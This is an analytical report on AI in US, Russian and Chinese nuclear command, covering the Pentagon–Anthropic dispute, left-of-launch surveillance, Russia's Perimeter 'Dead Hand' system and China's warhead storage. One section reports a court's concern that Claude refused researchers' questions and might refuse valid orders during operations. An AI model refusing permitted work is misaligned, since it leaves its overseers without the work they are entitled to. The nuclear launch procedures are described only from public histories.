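Using AI to predict repairs is the least alarming proposal. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force told the 2025 panel that AI could use past data to plan maintenance and upgrades before equipment failed. She did not say that anyone was doing this for nuclear systems. Staff would usually have days or weeks to notice a bad prediction. A bad prediction would affect a launch decision only in a case such as a radar failing just before an alarm, leaving officers with one source of data where they expected two.

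### A low priority for the Pentagon

Scharre and Depp conclude that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" to other military uses for now. They find that the Pentagon is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and they cite its use of AI in the war against Iran. The public record largely supports their conclusion.

| Job for AI | In nuclear command | Elsewhere in the US military by early 2026 |
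|---|---|---|
| Combine and check warning data | One project in development in 2024, another announced in 2026 | In use to help monitor domestic airspace |
| Plan and compare options | Tools in development | In use, including for the war against Iran |
| Choose a route for messages | Discussed | Neuman mentioned no example |
| Defend networks | Work continuing | In use for cyber operations |
| Predict maintenance | Discussed | In use |

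The low priority is some reassurance about the pace of change, but it may not last. If software works well in conventional planning, it will already be familiar and paid for, which will give commanders an obvious reason to extend it to nuclear planning.

### The dispute over shooting down a missile

In early 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic led to headlines about AI and nuclear attack. Anthropic's model, Claude, was already in use on classified military networks, where, according to the company, it helped to analyse intelligence, plan operations and conduct cyberwarfare. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

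The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about a conversation between Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a Washington Post report reprinted in the Philadelphia Inquirer, gives a defence official's version. The official said Michael asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental ballistic missile heading for the United States. In the official's paraphrase, Amodei replied that the Pentagon could call the company and they would work it out. An Anthropic spokesperson called this "patently false" and said the company had agreed to let Claude support missile defence.

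Albergotti (2026) published the story first, in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. He dated the exchange to early December, whereas the Post report implies January, and in his version the attack used hypersonic missiles. Sources close to Anthropic told him the company had offered an exception for missile defence, and the spokesman said every draft of its proposed contract had allowed that use. Michael later discussed the disagreement on a podcast where, according to The Republic, he described having only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile and said the military needs AI for Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. No recording or transcript of the original conversation is public, so outsiders cannot confirm what Amodei said.

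In every version, the question was about destroying an incoming missile, not launching an American one. The two actions call for different safeguards, because an interceptor fired at a false target may be wasted or hit something harmless, while a nuclear missile fired in response to a false alarm could start a war. A state could reasonably automate interception but forbid automating nuclear launch. Michael's argument that a human might be too slow is also much stronger for interception, which has to happen before the missile lands, than for retaliation, which can wait if enough of the nuclear force survives.

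The wider dispute did touch on nuclear launch in principle. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its technology to employ weapons, "nuclear or conventional", without human involvement. A senior defence official told the Post that a human remained in the loop for all decisions on whether to use nuclear weapons, and that there was "no policy under consideration to put this decision in the hands of AI". The official's statement is narrower than Cotton's 2025 promise because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. Paul Dean of the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative made a similar objection in the same report, asking how far AI would influence the person who decides.

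### The order to remove Anthropic's products

On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. A memo of 6 March from Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days to remove the company's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defence and cyber warfare (CBS News, *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). Davies told officials to give priority to systems that support such critical missions, according to Alper (2026), *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*.

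The order does not establish that Claude was running inside the nuclear command system. Davies applied it to every Pentagon system, and she could have listed nuclear weapons first because of the possible harm, whether or not she knew of any Anthropic software in nuclear systems. A source familiar with the military's use of Claude told CBS News that its main task was sifting intelligence reports. Anthropic did have a project with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US warheads, but Salem describes it as a tool to detect people misusing AI to learn about nuclear weapons.

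The Pentagon may not have known exactly where Anthropic's software was in use. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors to search their systems and report any Anthropic products, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The outlet notes that software firms often build on one another's products, so a user may not realise that an application depends on a particular model. A nuclear headquarters could in principle have the same problem with its ordinary office and planning software, although the equipment that carries launch orders has to pass a separate certification.

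In August a federal judge in California ruled against the Pentagon over the ban, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under a different law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court based its reasoning on the concern that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation and that this could lead to deaths. The government had shown that the model had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Amodei had objected that current AI is too unreliable to control weapons without endangering troops and civilians. Both concerns would also apply to nuclear command, because a model that refuses a valid order undermines positive control and one that acts wrongly undermines negative control. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* has since reported a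 Pentagon spokesperson's statement that the department no longer uses the company's products.

### Using AI against missiles before launch

The New Republic argues that the debate about humans in the loop has distracted attention from the danger of using AI in "left of launch" operations. Military planners use this phrase for action against an enemy's missiles before they take off, such as a cyber attack, sabotage or an air strike. AI could help by finding the launchers, predicting when a state is about to fire, and choosing what to disable.

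AI surveillance could make a nuclear strike more likely even if no one gives software launch authority. A state that believes American software can find its mobile launchers and submarines may conclude that it would lose its weapons if it waited, and so disperse them, raise their alert level or plan to fire sooner. American officers might read those moves as preparations for an attack. Shanahan, whom the magazine quotes, warns that AI surveillance of nuclear forces could increase the incentive to strike first, especially if a state also automated its decisions or launch processes. A state that feared for its arsenal would also have more reason to pre-delegate launch authority or to build a conditional trigger of its own.

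There is good evidence that the United States intends to stop enemy missiles before they are launched. The phrase "left of launch" appeared in a 2014 memo by the heads of the Army and Navy, and the first Trump administration's review of missile defence made attacks on enemy launchers part of the overall defence plan. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, told an interviewer that left-of-launch counterattacks would be a core component of it. The programme is expected to cost $185 billion, and several contractors are working on AI or data processing for it. In a joint statement, Russia and China have objected to its provision for destroying missiles before launch. They have an interest in presenting an American defence as aggressive, but their stated fear is also the one the argument predicts.

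There is less evidence that AI already guides such operations against nuclear forces. The magazine's main example is Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions. A trade publication reported in 2024 that Rhombus also tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. The company's product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78 per cent, were accurate. That figure covers predictions of every kind, so it does not show how well the product would predict a nuclear launch.

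Even a real accuracy of 78 per cent would be far too low for this purpose, because launches are so rare. If only one of 1,000 suspicious movements at missile bases preceded a real attack, a program that was right 78 per cent of the time, whether or not an attack was coming, would raise about 220 false alarms and have a 78 per cent chance of catching the real one. Fewer than one alarm in 280 would be genuine. A commander who struck because of an alarm would almost certainly be attacking a state that had no plan to fire.

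Better analysis can also calm a crisis. Rhombus says it helped reduce tension between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for nuclear escalation. This is the company's own account, but a reasonable example of how the same surveillance might prevent a war.

In spring 2026, an AI-assisted intelligence report from outside the nuclear system wrongly identified a Chinese ship as carrying components related to nuclear weapons, and nearly led to an American boarding operation, according to a Pentagon account in The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project said that an analyst seemed to have used an ordinary chatbot to help write the report. The account is second-hand, and the case involved a ship rather than a missile. But the error required no special weapon or change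 in nuclear policy, which is a reason to think that such errors are a nearer danger than an AI with launch authority.

### The limits of testimony and contracts

Cotton was asking Congress for people and equipment when he testified, so he had reason to present his command as modern and to reassure his audience. His statement is reliable evidence of what Strategic Command wanted and was willing to promise. It does not show how the command's software divides work between people and machines, or whether an officer could overrule the result in the time available.

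Contracts and job advertisements have a similar weakness. They show what the government is spending money on, often only in terms as broad as "strategic decision making", but a project can fail or change, and the most sensitive work may never appear in a public record. Even a supplier may not know whether anyone has used its model to help prepare a nuclear option. Anthropic told an appeals court that it could neither see nor control its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

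## Russia: Perimeter and the chain of command, from designers' accounts

Most public knowledge of Russia's nuclear command comes from Soviet officers and engineers who talked after the Cold War, and from the researchers who interviewed them. Russia has no equivalent of the congressional hearings that reveal something of American plans. Much of what the officers and engineers described is about Perimeter, which Western writers call Dead Hand, a system for ordering retaliation after a decapitation strike. It is usually cited as the counterexample to the claim that no state would let a machine launch nuclear weapons. In some accounts Perimeter launches by itself, but people who worked on it say that officers in a bunker would make the final decision.

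### The ordinary chain of command

Perimeter is a backup to the ordinary procedure, in which political and military leaders decide together in two stages. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives the fullest reconstruction of the Soviet procedure. Pavel Podvig, who runs the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, thinks the basic design remains in use.

When the early-warning system raises an alarm, it also classifies the threat, for example as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. Once the General Staff's command centre has validated the alarm, the duty officer calls the country's leaders over a secure network, Kavkaz. The call probably has to include the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Each of the three has a Cheget, a portable terminal in a briefcase. Kavkaz connects to Kazbek, a larger system that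 links everyone involved in commanding the strategic nuclear forces.

If the leaders agree to act, they use their terminals to send a "preliminary command", which only enables the launch equipment to carry out a launch order. In peacetime the equipment is physically unable to do so. The General Staff then waits for proof of an attack, which would normally mean nuclear explosions on Russian territory. Only after that would the leaders send the launch order, and they could still decide not to. Gennady Khromov, whom Podvig interviewed in 2002, suggested that Soviet leaders might have treated a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, as an accident.

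Sources disagree about whose consent the procedure requires. Leonid Ryabikhin, a Russian arms control researcher who served in the Soviet air force, writes in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019) that permission takes effect when codes arrive from at least two of the three briefcases. If he is right, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff could authorise a launch without the president, and the president could not do so alone. Podvig finds no reliable information about who has to join the call, but thinks the Soviet leader almost certainly lacked sole authority.

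The attempted coup of August 1991 produced some rare sworn testimony. Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, translates passages from a book by the prosecutors who investigated the plotters. At 16:32 on 18 August, the officers in charge of Mikhail Gorbachev's briefcase at his holiday residence lost their links to Moscow. A general who supported the coup told them this was how it should be. The next day, the General Staff had them flown back to Moscow with the terminal, after its memory had been erased. The two men who held the other briefcases supported the coup, but according to Tsypkin, operators in Moscow deactivated those terminals as well.

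Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who commanded the General Staff division responsible for the president's terminal, told investigators that nobody could command the nuclear forces once that terminal was disconnected. But Yuri Maslyukov, who headed the commission supervising the Soviet arms industry, said the General Staff could launch a retaliatory strike without the president's authorisation. Boldyrev may have been describing the normal procedure and Maslyukov an emergency one. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, sided with Maslyukov, writing that the Russian and American militaries each held all the codes they needed to order an all-out attack. In both countries, the leader's briefcase is evidence of his authority, but the military may be able to launch without it.

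The Soviet warning system seems to have been more automated than the American one. Ryabikhin reports that its chief designers wanted to automate warning messages as far as possible. They first planned a visual channel for an operator to evaluate the satellite data, but later removed it. They argued that experts write and test the software carefully, while an operator has less training and may be upset. The system moves an alarm from one threat level to the next automatically, though an operator can argue through a separate channel that the alarm is a mistake. Podvig thinks the most serious alarms may reach the General Staff before anyone has evaluated them.

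People must still send the preliminary command and then the launch order before a missile is launched. But a leader who received such an alarm might have only the software's assessment to go on. Ryabikhin also describes a new generation of Russia's command system, due to enter service after 2016, that can send orders directly to the launchers, which leaves local crews with less to do.

### Why Soviet planners wanted a backup

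In the second half of the 1960s, a high-level Soviet commission recommended that the country absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate. Planners also considered launch on warning but rejected it, because American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos. Soviet radars, which stood on Soviet territory, would also have given leaders little time, and satellites would not have helped much. The military could accept heavy losses because it planned to hit relatively few targets. According to one document that Podvig cites, it expected only about 15 per cent of its mobile missile launchers to survive and thought those could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

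Missiles that survive an attack are useless if nobody can order their launch. Blair (2014) argued that neither superpower could risk absorbing an attack before retaliating, because the other could easily kill its leaders or cut them off from their forces. Podvig is less pessimistic about the Soviet position, but he also treats decapitation as the weak point of a strategy that relied on waiting. Soviet engineers responded with backup command posts, varied communication links and Perimeter.

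The best-known account of Perimeter is Nicholas Thompson's 2009 Wired article, *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*. Thompson links the system to the tension of the Reagan years, including the American plan for a missile shield and the arrival of Pershing II missiles in Germany in December 1983. Soviet planners assumed that the Pershings would leave them 10 to 15 minutes between radar warning and impact. However, Blair dates Perimeter's design to the 1970s, so the Pershings cannot have been the original reason for it, although they probably made the military more eager to finish it.

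Thompson's main source was Valery Yarynich, a colonel who spent 30 years in the Strategic Rocket Forces and the General Staff. According to an article in West Hawaii Today (2012), Yarynich had shown that a radio signal could get out of a command post dug into a mountain, and his superiors then asked him to fix a "troubled system, partially automatic", which was Perimeter. Thompson says it entered service in 1985, while Ryabikhin gives 1986, citing the Russian defence ministry's website. The dates may refer to different stages of the same process.

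### How Perimeter would work

Blair, Thompson and Podvig agree on the broad sequence, though each has details that the others lack.

1. Leaders or senior officers switch the system on during a crisis. Blair writes that the General Staff would do this by sending a message to a radio station near Moscow, and that the message contains part of the code that unlocks the missiles. In Podvig's version, the preliminary command itself authorises a reserve command post to issue a launch order later, if certain conditions are met.
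2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on home soil by measuring ground tremors, radiation and air pressure.
3. If they find any, the system checks whether the General Staff can still communicate. If it can, and there are no more signs of attack for a set time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system assumes that somebody in authority is alive and shuts down.
4. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker. Thompson writes that this might be a minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old junior officer.
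5. If the launch order goes out, command rockets take off and broadcast it by radio for about half an hour as they fly over the missile fields. Modern missiles that receive the signal launch without any action by their local crews.

The General Staff tested the last step on 13 November 1984, activating the system from a simulated war room in Leningrad. A radio station near Moscow sent an order to a command rocket at a test site in southern Russia. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and passed the order to a large missile there, which left its silo 40 minutes after the first launch and flew to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the missiles, which at first looked like part of an ordinary trial. Blair learned the purpose of the test from Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details. The test is good evidence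 that a rocket could relay a launch order, but it doesn't show whether a person had to approve the order first.

Perimeter is a conditional trigger, in the terms used for American pre-delegation. It resembles the Furtherance orders, but American commanders had to establish for themselves that the president was dead or missing, while Perimeter's sensors and communications equipment would check the conditions for the officers in the bunker.

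The conditions are also less independent than they look. Blair writes that the equipment detects explosions "in the vicinity", whereas Thompson refers to a hit anywhere on Soviet soil. If Blair is right, a single explosion near Moscow could meet two of the conditions at once, by setting off the sensors and cutting the links to the General Staff. Protection against a mistake would then depend mostly on the initial decision to switch the system on and on the officers in the bunker.

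According to Blair, the General Staff would send part of the unlock code to the radio station, where equipment would compose a launch order containing the complete codes. Soviet leaders were thus apparently willing to give nuclear codes to a machine in an emergency. The main dispute is whether the machine could use them without a person's agreement.

### Whether a person makes the last decision

Blair made the system public in The New York Times in October 1993. He had been a launch officer for American Minuteman missiles and had conducted scores of long interviews with officers in charge of the Russian arsenal. He wrote that Perimeter could launch thousands of warheads automatically, but also that a small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures" while everything else was automated. The team would be a safeguard only if it could refuse to carry out those procedures, and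 Blair did not say whether it could.

A New York Times report on Blair's claims, reprinted in the Roanoke Times (1993), found American officials and experts divided. Some intelligence officials said the available evidence did not support him. Stephen Meyer, a Russian military expert at MIT, called the account credible because specialists had known many of the pieces for some time. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, said his instinct was that the Russians would not do such a thing, but he would not rule it out. They were all judging Blair's reliability and the plausibility of his story, and none claimed to have inspected the system.

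Former Soviet officials gave their own accounts in interviews with BDM, a Pentagon contractor. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes the project, which questioned senior defence figures around the end of the Soviet Union. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collects the testimony. David Hoffman of The Washington Post later wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the arms race that drew largely on the papers of Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee staff member who kept detailed notebooks, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*.

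| Person | How he knew | What he said about automation |
|---|---|---|
| Valery Yarynich | Helped to build Perimeter | Officers in the bunker can launch but do not have to; the high command rejected fully automatic designs |
| Varfolomei Korobushin | Deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces | Once switched on in a crisis, the system would launch all missiles automatically when its sensors detected an attack |
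| Andrian Danilevich | Adviser on doctrine to the chief of the General Staff | The military considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous |
| Vitaly Katayev | Central Committee arms specialist | The system worked by the early 1980s but was not completely automatic; people would switch it on in a crisis and sensors would trigger it |
| Viktor Surikov | Deputy director of a missile research institute | Engineers designed an automatic system, but Marshal Akhromeyev rejected it on Korobushin's advice |
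| Blair | Interviewed designers and operators | Automatic apart from a small team's mechanical tasks |
| David Hoffman | Worked from Katayev's papers | Three duty officers would decide; planners abandoned a fully automatic version |
| Podvig | Worked from Soviet documents, interviews and a book by Yarynich | The response was not automatic, but how much freedom the officers had is unknown |

Only the first five had inside knowledge, and Yarynich is the only one of them known to have worked on Perimeter directly. Korobushin's testimony is the strongest support for a fully automatic system, but it is hard to reconcile with Surikov's, because Surikov says Korobushin advised against building one. Korobushin may have described a design as if it were in service, or the two men may have meant different projects. Katayev's statement could fit either view, since a system that people switch on and sensors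 trigger might or might not leave a decision to the officers on duty.

A 1985 document, which appears in Podvig's post *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2006), is more helpful than any of these recollections. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for military industry, listed ways to make the strategic forces more effective. He complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system", which the top leadership would activate in a crisis. He added that the Soviet Union would notify its adversary.

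Belyakov wrote this in 1985, the year Perimeter entered service according to Thompson. An official of his rank would hardly have complained that such a proposal was neglected if the military had just built the same thing, so his memo supports Yarynich's claim that Perimeter was not fully automatic. Podvig goes further and concludes that the command system has never operated in automatic mode. He may be right, but a memo from 1985 cannot show what the Soviet Union or Russia did later.

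Some of the disagreement comes from using "automatic" for two different parts of the process. Podvig accepts that missiles could leave their silos without any action by division or regiment crews, but he denies that this has much to do with whether a machine decides to retaliate. Blair's article describes both the launch and the decision but does little to distinguish them. By 2007 Blair was calling the retaliation "semi-automatic".

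The better-supported account is that a person makes the last decision. That person is the only check left once the order is ready, because the command rockets bypass the crews who might hesitate. American launch crews, by contrast, still work under the two-person rule.

The officer might not stop a mistaken launch. Thompson suggested to Yarynich that anyone in that position would launch, because he would be alone or nearly so, trained to follow a checklist, and surrounded by evidence that an enemy had just destroyed his country. Asked what he would do, Yarynich replied that he could not say whether he would push the button. His answer suggests that the officer has a real choice, but it also means that nobody can count on him to prevent a mistake. An account posted on Daily Kos (2009) describes a checklist on which three or four duty officers confirm that someone has switched the system on,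 that the lines to the leadership are dead and that there are signs of nuclear strikes. The officers would know about the attack mainly through instruments, and with the phones dead they could not ask anyone else.

This history partly supports the claim that no state would give an AI the nuclear codes. According to Yarynich, Soviet engineers designed several systems that could retaliate without any human involvement, and the high command rejected them all, even though it feared decapitation, the situation in which such a machine is most tempting. But Soviet leaders automated almost everything except the final decision, and a senior official wanted them to automate that too. The history also counts against the view in AI Frontiers that autocrats would be especially reluctant to give up such power. The Soviet leadership was prepared to let it pass to whichever officer was on shift if its own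 members were dead or out of reach.

### Waiting for explosions

A state that launches on warning acts on sensor data on missiles still in flight. Perimeter does nothing until nuclear weapons have exploded on the country's own territory, which is much easier to confirm than a distant launch. A software fault might produce a false missile track, but it would not also shake the ground and raise radiation levels. The drawback of waiting is that the country loses whatever the first explosions destroy.

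Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that Perimeter made it easier for a leader to wait before launching. Suppose radar shows what might be an attack but is really a flock of geese. A leader who fears decapitation has about 10 minutes to launch or risk losing the ability to retaliate. With Perimeter, he can switch the system on and wait, because somebody else can still retaliate if he dies. If nothing explodes, the system stands down. Zheleznyakov said the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists" on the Soviet side.

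The argument would also explain why the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, even from its own arms negotiators. George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency, told Thompson he had never heard of it. A doomsday machine can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, as the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* pointed out, so the secrecy makes more sense if the system was meant to reassure Soviet leaders. The Soviets may also have kept it secret out of habit, or for fear that the Americans would find a way to disable it. Belyakov, at least, saw the system as a way to deter the enemy, since he wanted the enemy to know about it.

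The case for Perimeter is logically sound, because a leader who is sure of retaliation has less reason to hurry. The evidence that the system ever worked this way is weaker. Yarynich and Zheleznyakov gave Thompson no example of a leader who switched it on and felt able to wait. But while the system is on, an isolated nuclear explosion, from an accident or a limited strike, could begin a full retaliation if communications failed at the same moment. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch clearly rose in a crisis. Podvig notes that leaders might send the preliminary command fairly readily, since it is not a launch order. If that command also gives a reserve post conditional launch authority, as he believes, they might activate the backup during an alarm that later proved false.

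In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union began to shorten the wait before launching. It hardened its silos and other equipment so that missiles could launch during an attack, even if warheads had struck neighbouring silos. This was not launch on warning, because the order would still have depended on detecting explosions.

In its 2020 doctrine, Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it received "reliable data" that ballistic missiles were on their way to Russia or its allies. In 2024 it extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other "air and space attack means". Podvig reads both versions as permitting a launch on sensor data alone, but suspects that the aim may be to keep an attacker guessing, because the reasons for waiting until a warhead explodes have not changed. If he is wrong and Russia would launch on sensor data, its warning software would matter far more than Perimeter,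 since a false alarm could lead to a launch before anything had exploded.

### Perimeter today

Russian officials have confirmed little except that the system still exists. In 2011 General Sergei Karakayev, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter was on combat duty. A serving commander should know, but he also has an interest in making enemies believe it. In 2009 Thompson told ABC News that the system remained in place "on lower alert" (*Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*). He acknowledged in his Wired article that nobody in the United States had up-to-date information.

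In November 2018 a Russian news agency reported on an interview with General Viktor Yesin, who had left his post as chief of staff of the Rocket Forces more than 20 years earlier. The headline, translated in Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, was that Perimeter "has been modernized", but it gave no details of what changed. Yesin also warned that the system might become ineffective once the United States withdrew from the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, presumably because missiles based closer to Russia would arrive sooner.

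The Moscow Times (2020) reported that President Putin had told officials to keep upgrading the nuclear command systems, however modern they already were. His remark shows that modernisation is a priority, but it does not describe Perimeter's design. The newspaper also mentioned reports that Perimeter would trigger missile launches automatically, but it cited no new witness on whether the system is automated.

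In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, also used the name as a threat, alluding to Dead Hand in an online quarrel with President Trump. Trump replied on 1 August that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions. Medvedev did not hold any of the three posts that come with a briefcase. He gave no technical information, and his remark is not evidence that anyone had switched the system on or altered it. It does show that Dead Hand now serves as public deterrence, roughly as Yarynich recommended in 2009 when he told Thompson that Russia should publicise the system.

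No source offers good evidence that Perimeter uses machine learning. Ryabikhin mentions a claim that its central component relies on artificial intelligence software, but calls this unconfirmed. He adds that the system's capabilities are unknown and that most public knowledge of it consists of rumours in Western media. The conditions Thompson describes don't require machine learning, since an engineer in the early 1980s could have implemented them with sensors, timers and fixed rules.

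Russia could have added newer software without telling anyone. But if it wanted to use machine learning in nuclear command, the early-warning system seems a more likely place for it than Perimeter. The early-warning system's designers already preferred algorithms to operators, and machine learning is useful for telling a missile from a harmless object but not for checking whether a phone line is dead, as Perimeter does.

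### The limits of memoir and interview

Podvig calls the Soviet record fragmentary. He finds almost no documents about nuclear accidents, for example, and relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. The evidence about Perimeter has the same weakness, and it comes from fewer sources than the number of published accounts suggests. Thompson, Podvig and Tsypkin all draw on Yarynich, who, like Blair, had been writing about Perimeter since 1993, so they may be repeating him when they agree. Thompson interviewed him, Podvig cites his book for the conditions under which the reserve command post could act, and Tsypkin cites it for the briefcases.

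Yarynich was an unusually good witness, but he was proud of the system and believed it made a mistaken launch less likely. He also campaigned against nuclear weapons. In an obituary, Hallam, an Australian activist, recalled organising a speaking tour for him a few months before his death in December 2012. These commitments gave Yarynich reason to stress that a human would make the last decision. Belyakov's memo matters so much because it supports him on the main point, even though Belyakov wanted the opposite.

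Secrecy also limited what each insider could know. Yuli Kvitsinsky, the chief Soviet arms negotiator when engineers were building Perimeter, said nobody had told him about it. A general might hear that a project had gone ahead without learning that its designers had removed the automatic trigger, which would explain some of the contradictions in the BDM interviews. Others refused to talk. When Thompson raised the subject with Vladimir Dvorkin, another former Rocket Forces official, Dvorkin had him shown out almost immediately.

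The testimony about the 1991 coup is stronger, because investigators questioned several officers soon afterwards about specific events, some of which the officers could time to the minute. But those officers looked after the president's briefcase, so their evidence doesn't show what would happen in Perimeter's bunker. Even Yarynich could not describe the bunker as it was in 2009. He told Thompson that engineers had kept upgrading the system, so the launch control might be a button, a key or some other kind of switch.

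## China: a command system inferred from outside

Outsiders study Chinese nuclear command through satellite images, a few official texts, articles by Chinese scholars and officers, and American intelligence estimates. They have no congressional testimony to read and no retired designers to interview like those who described Perimeter. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), the latest China edition of the Nuclear Notebook survey, warns that governments and analysts often build on one another's figures without saying so. Several reports that agree may therefore share one origin. Even within China, many top officials and experts know little about their government's nuclear strategy, the China specialist Tong Zhao has written, according to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*.

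The evidence shows fairly clearly that China is building forces it could launch more quickly, but it is far harder to tell how much of the warning or the launch decision it has automated.

### Who can order a launch

A launch order would come from the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's highest military body, which Xi Jinping chairs. In an April 2026 report to a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, quoted by Kristensen and colleagues, China described its nuclear command as "highly centralized" and the process as "lean and efficient". According to the report, the commission would order a higher alert if China came under nuclear threat, and a counterstrike would follow a nuclear attack. The report is good evidence of which body is in charge, but it is generic and gives no procedure.

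The Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, would carry out most of the order. Six of its nine bases run missile brigades, and another looks after the central stock of warheads. Outside analysts have reconstructed six stages of alert.

1. The forces stand at day-to-day readiness.
2. Missile bases speed up launch preparations and tighten security.
3. The bases, including their air defences and ground crews, move to maximum readiness.
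4. Designated base commanders receive authority to launch, but only once a formal order arrives from the commission.
5. A preparatory order sets exact timings and sends mobile launchers to their launch sites, while silo crews do their own pre-launch work.
6. The commission issues the formal launch order.

In the fourth stage, commanders still have to wait for an order, so it differs from the pre-delegation Eisenhower approved. The fifth resembles the Soviet preliminary command, which prepared the forces without ordering them to fire. The sequence is less certain than the commission's role because it is a reconstruction. It also describes missile bases, so it may not apply to submarines.

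Neither description settles whether Xi could order a launch alone, as an American president can, or would need the agreement of other members. Nor does either explain what would happen if he were dead or out of reach. A vice-chairman might take over, or the commission might act as a group, but these are guesses. Eisenhower delegated his authority and Soviet engineers built Perimeter to prepare for the loss of the leader. Kristensen and colleagues mention no Chinese counterpart to either, but China is so secretive that this is weak evidence that none exists.

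### Warheads apart from missiles

Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it repeated this in a white paper in late 2025. Its usual posture is consistent with a plan to retaliate after an attack. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has about 620 warheads and stores nearly all of them away from the missiles, in a hardened central facility in the Qinling mountains and at regional storage sites. The Central Military Commission controls the central storage. In a crisis it would release the warheads, and special units would move them to the missile brigades, probably by road and rail.

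Under this posture, a false alarm can't quickly become a nuclear launch. If a satellite wrongly reported an attack, no program could answer with a nuclear strike from a missile that had no warhead. People would first have to fetch and mount the warhead, and in the meantime they would notice that nothing had exploded. Separate storage is a strong negative control regardless of what the software does.

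China would not need to hurry after a real attack either. Its mobile launchers can hide in tunnels across vast mountain areas, and Kristensen and colleagues argue that even a large nuclear power could not destroy them all. They also expect any attack to follow a period of rising tension, which would give China time to mount its warheads. China therefore had little reason to automate a launch for the sake of speed, though fear of decapitation could still have given it a reason, as it did for Soviet planners.

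The evidence that China stores warheads separately from missiles comes from vague official language and foreign estimates. China says it normally keeps a "moderate level of alert", which could include a few units with warheads already installed. The Pentagon's 2024 report said that some units stood at heightened readiness while others kept launchers, missiles and warheads apart. Kristensen (2026), in a note to the Notebook's table of forces, estimated that about 34 warheads were on missiles in January 2026. The estimate carries "considerable uncertainty" and relies partly on what American officials have said in private.

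### Signs of a faster posture

In its latest annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, the US Department of Defense judges that China probably made progress in 2024 towards an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which is close to launch on warning. The department expects China to keep refining this capability for the rest of the decade.

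The table sorts the main signs by the type of evidence behind them.

| Development | Type of evidence | How firmly it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| About 350 new silos, 320 of them in three desert fields | Commercial satellite images | Firmly for the silos, but not for what is inside them |
| Missiles in more than 100 of the desert silos | US intelligence estimate | Moderately; commercial images have shown no widespread loading |
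| Five early-warning satellites by early 2025 | US intelligence estimate | Fairly well, though the department calls their infrared sensors only "likely" |
| Large radars that detect missiles thousands of kilometres away | US intelligence estimate | Fairly well for the radars, less so for their purpose |
| Several long-range missiles launched in quick succession in December 2024 | US intelligence estimate | Fairly well for rapid firing, but not for a launch in response to a warning |
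| Submarines on patrol with nuclear warheads | Private remarks by US officials | Weakly; nobody has confirmed it |

Missiles in fixed silos give a state a reason to launch on warning, and the missiles for China's desert silos burn solid fuel, which makes a quick launch easier. But Kristensen and colleagues think China probably had several reasons to build the silos, including overcoming missile defences, balancing its mobile launchers and gaining prestige. The number of silos would also complicate an American attack, whether or not China would launch on warning.

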